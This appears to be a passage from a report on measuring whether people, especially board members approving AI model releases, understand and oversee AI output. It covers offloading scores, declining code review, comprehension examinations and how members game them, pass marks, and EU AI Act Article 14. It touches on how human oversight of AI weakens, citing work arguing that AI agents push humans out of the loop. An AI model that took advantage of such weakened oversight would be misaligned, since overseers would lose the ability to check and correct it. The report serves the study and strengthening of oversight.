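Suppose an analyst prepares a briefing in 12 steps, four of them with AI. If those four would have taken 12 steps without AI, the whole job would have taken 20, and the score is (20 − 12) ÷ 20 = 0.4. In practice, software records the person's keystrokes and screen. A language model then divides the recording into steps and estimates how an average person would have done the AI-assisted steps without AI. Human judges found more than 85% of a sample of these estimates plausible.

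Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 freelance programmers who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four hours. Earlier research suggests that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, and the average score was indeed higher in the one-hour group (0.451 against 0.308). The share of code written by AI and the programmers' own ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups.

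The score's link with understanding is much weaker. Each programmer answered ten questions about how their own program worked, and the correlation between these marks and the offloading score was only −0.145. With 40 people, a correlation that small could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out a cluster of 11 people, about 30% of the total, who had offloaded a lot and still understood their programs. Removing people who don't fit a pattern will always strengthen it, so the second figure is weak evidence of a link. The cluster evidently shows that people can use AI heavily and still understand their programs well. Five of its members said they had used the AI for features they did not know how to build, and one described planning back and forth with it.

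The score suits the staff who prepare a briefing better than the directors who read it. A director never did most of that work herself, so counting the steps the AI saved her makes little sense. Few directors would agree to have their screens recorded, either.

Programmers' comments on one another's code show how such an indicator behaves on a large scale. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public software repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, and counted the comments human reviewers made per line of new code. By June 2026, the rate on changes with detectable AI use had fallen to 36% of its level in early 2024, before AI agents were common, and the rate on other changes had fallen to 46%. A human still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, much as in 2024, so a company that tracked only whether a review took place would have missed the drop in comments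 on those changes.

The fall suggests that each line of code gets less attention, but the typical regular contributor also submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. If that increase applied to all the code in the comparison, comments per line at 46% of the earlier rate would still mean about 30% more comments in total (2.8 × 0.46 ≈ 1.3). Reviewers may be working as hard as ever and still falling behind. The "other" group also includes AI-written code that left no trace of AI use. Bodkin and colleagues warn that stable figures are not evidence of good comprehension and that changed figures do not prove poor comprehension. They use such figures only to decide where an auditor should look first.

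*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of indicators for AI companies. Several concern oversight, such as the time researchers spend reviewing AI output and how often defects get past review. The indicator best suited to a board is a short survey after every high-stakes decision. Respondents report whether an AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised. Chan and colleagues caution that people may understate the AI's role to protect their reputations.

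### How people game the measures

Members who want a good score can learn to pass the test without understanding the decision, and their staff may help them.

The most obvious way to pass a defence without understanding the material is to rehearse the answers. After two defences, everyone knows the five questions, and an AI assistant can write a model answer to each. The examiner should keep testing the same five capabilities but change the facts, as with the contractors who shared hospital accounts, and should ask at least one follow-up question after every answer, such as "Where in the documents did you find that?"

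A member who flags every claim will never miss an error, so the scoring should also penalise false alarms. If a caught error earns three points and a false alarm loses one, a member who flags all 40 claims, 8 of which are wrong, scores 8 × 3 − 32 = −8. A colleague who catches five errors and raises three false alarms scores 12. Under this rule, a member should flag a claim only if they think it is more than 25% likely to be wrong.

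Members may also learn to recognise the testers' style of error, as airport screeners might with the fake threat images projected into their X-ray scans. The tester can use a different writer for each exercise and reword eight sound claims so that edited text is no longer a clue. The tester can also check for remaining clues by giving the briefing to a few outsiders who don't have the source documents. If they can pick out false facts that only the documents reveal, they are detecting them from the writing.

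The passive indicators are the easiest to game. A member can leave the briefing open while she is away, or ask questions that her assistant wrote. The company should not set targets for these indicators and should use them only to decide where to look more closely.

### What should follow a poor result

The right response depends on who failed and on what:

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
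| One or two members fail on the same subject | They haven't studied it | An hour with an expert, then new questions on that subject |
| Nearly everyone fails on the same question | The briefing explained it badly or left it out | A different briefing, perhaps written by a person |
| Most members fail on several subjects | They had too little time | A delay |
| Members keep accepting one kind of wrong advice | They can't judge the AI on that subject | Narrower use: the AI supplies evidence there but no recommendation |

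Delay can also do harm. In the earlier example, selling the medical model directly to hospitals would help 50,000 patients in the first year, so a two-week delay affects nearly 2,000 of them. A member who can't defend releasing the model may be no better able to defend holding it back. One workable rule allows a single two-week postponement. If members still can't answer the questions after that, the board votes anyway and the minutes list the ones they couldn't answer. A comprehension audit is stricter, since a failure pauses the release until the team closes the gap. A board could adopt that rule for its riskiest decisions.

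If results stay poor all year, the board should change how it works. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged use of AI wears down the abilities that overseers need. They want organisations to rotate the role, preserve overseers' skills in the subject itself and train them to recognise fatigue. They also want developers to build in points that make people stop and think. The board could have a different pair of members prepare for each decision from the source documents alone. Over four decisions, eight of the nine members would have a turn.

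### Setting a pass mark

Any pass mark is a choice, so the board has to justify the one it uses. The pass mark for the sample examination is six points out of ten.

Experts can check whether six is reasonable with a method used in many professional examinations. They imagine a member who is just good enough to vote on the release and estimate how many points she would earn on each question. If the average estimates for the five questions are 1.3, 1.4, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.6, the total is 6.2, close to the chosen mark.

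The volunteers who help to check whether the examination measures understanding can also help to set the mark. Suppose 20 of them read only the AI's summary and 20 read the documents, with these invented results:

| Pass mark | Document readers who fail | Summary readers who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 6 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 7 | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

If both mistakes are equally harmful, six is the best pass mark because it produces seven mistakes, against nine and eleven for the other two marks. Seven is better only if passing someone who doesn't understand is more than five times as harmful as failing someone who does. The board can debate that ratio more easily than it can debate how much understanding is enough in the abstract. It should publish the mark and its reasons before the first test, and not lower the mark after seeing the scores.

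Padmakumar and colleagues also had to choose a pass mark. They set it at a third of full marks on the questions about the program, but only as an illustration. For real use, they suggest basing it on how well programmers with a good long-term record understand their code. A board could likewise set its pass mark by testing a few respected directors from other companies.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

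Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, including listed uses in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Briefing a board on model releases is probably not a listed use, so the article is more a point of comparison for such a board than an obligation.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

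- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it

The article does not require anyone to test whether the overseers can do these things. It comes closest to prescribing a human check when a system identifies people from their faces or other physical traits, where, with some exceptions, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require a test either.

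The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 and systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Under the same regulation, organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to help them learn.

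Even when Article 14 applies, it will be hard to tell whether an organisation has met it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds the requirement about awareness of automation bias difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act places too much of the burden on developers, although working conditions contribute to the bias as well as design. Whether people oversee a system "effectively" is also hard to establish. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which no one could measure on a board that makes four decisions a year. If the board in this example examined its members, it would therefore be choosing to go well beyond what the Act requires.
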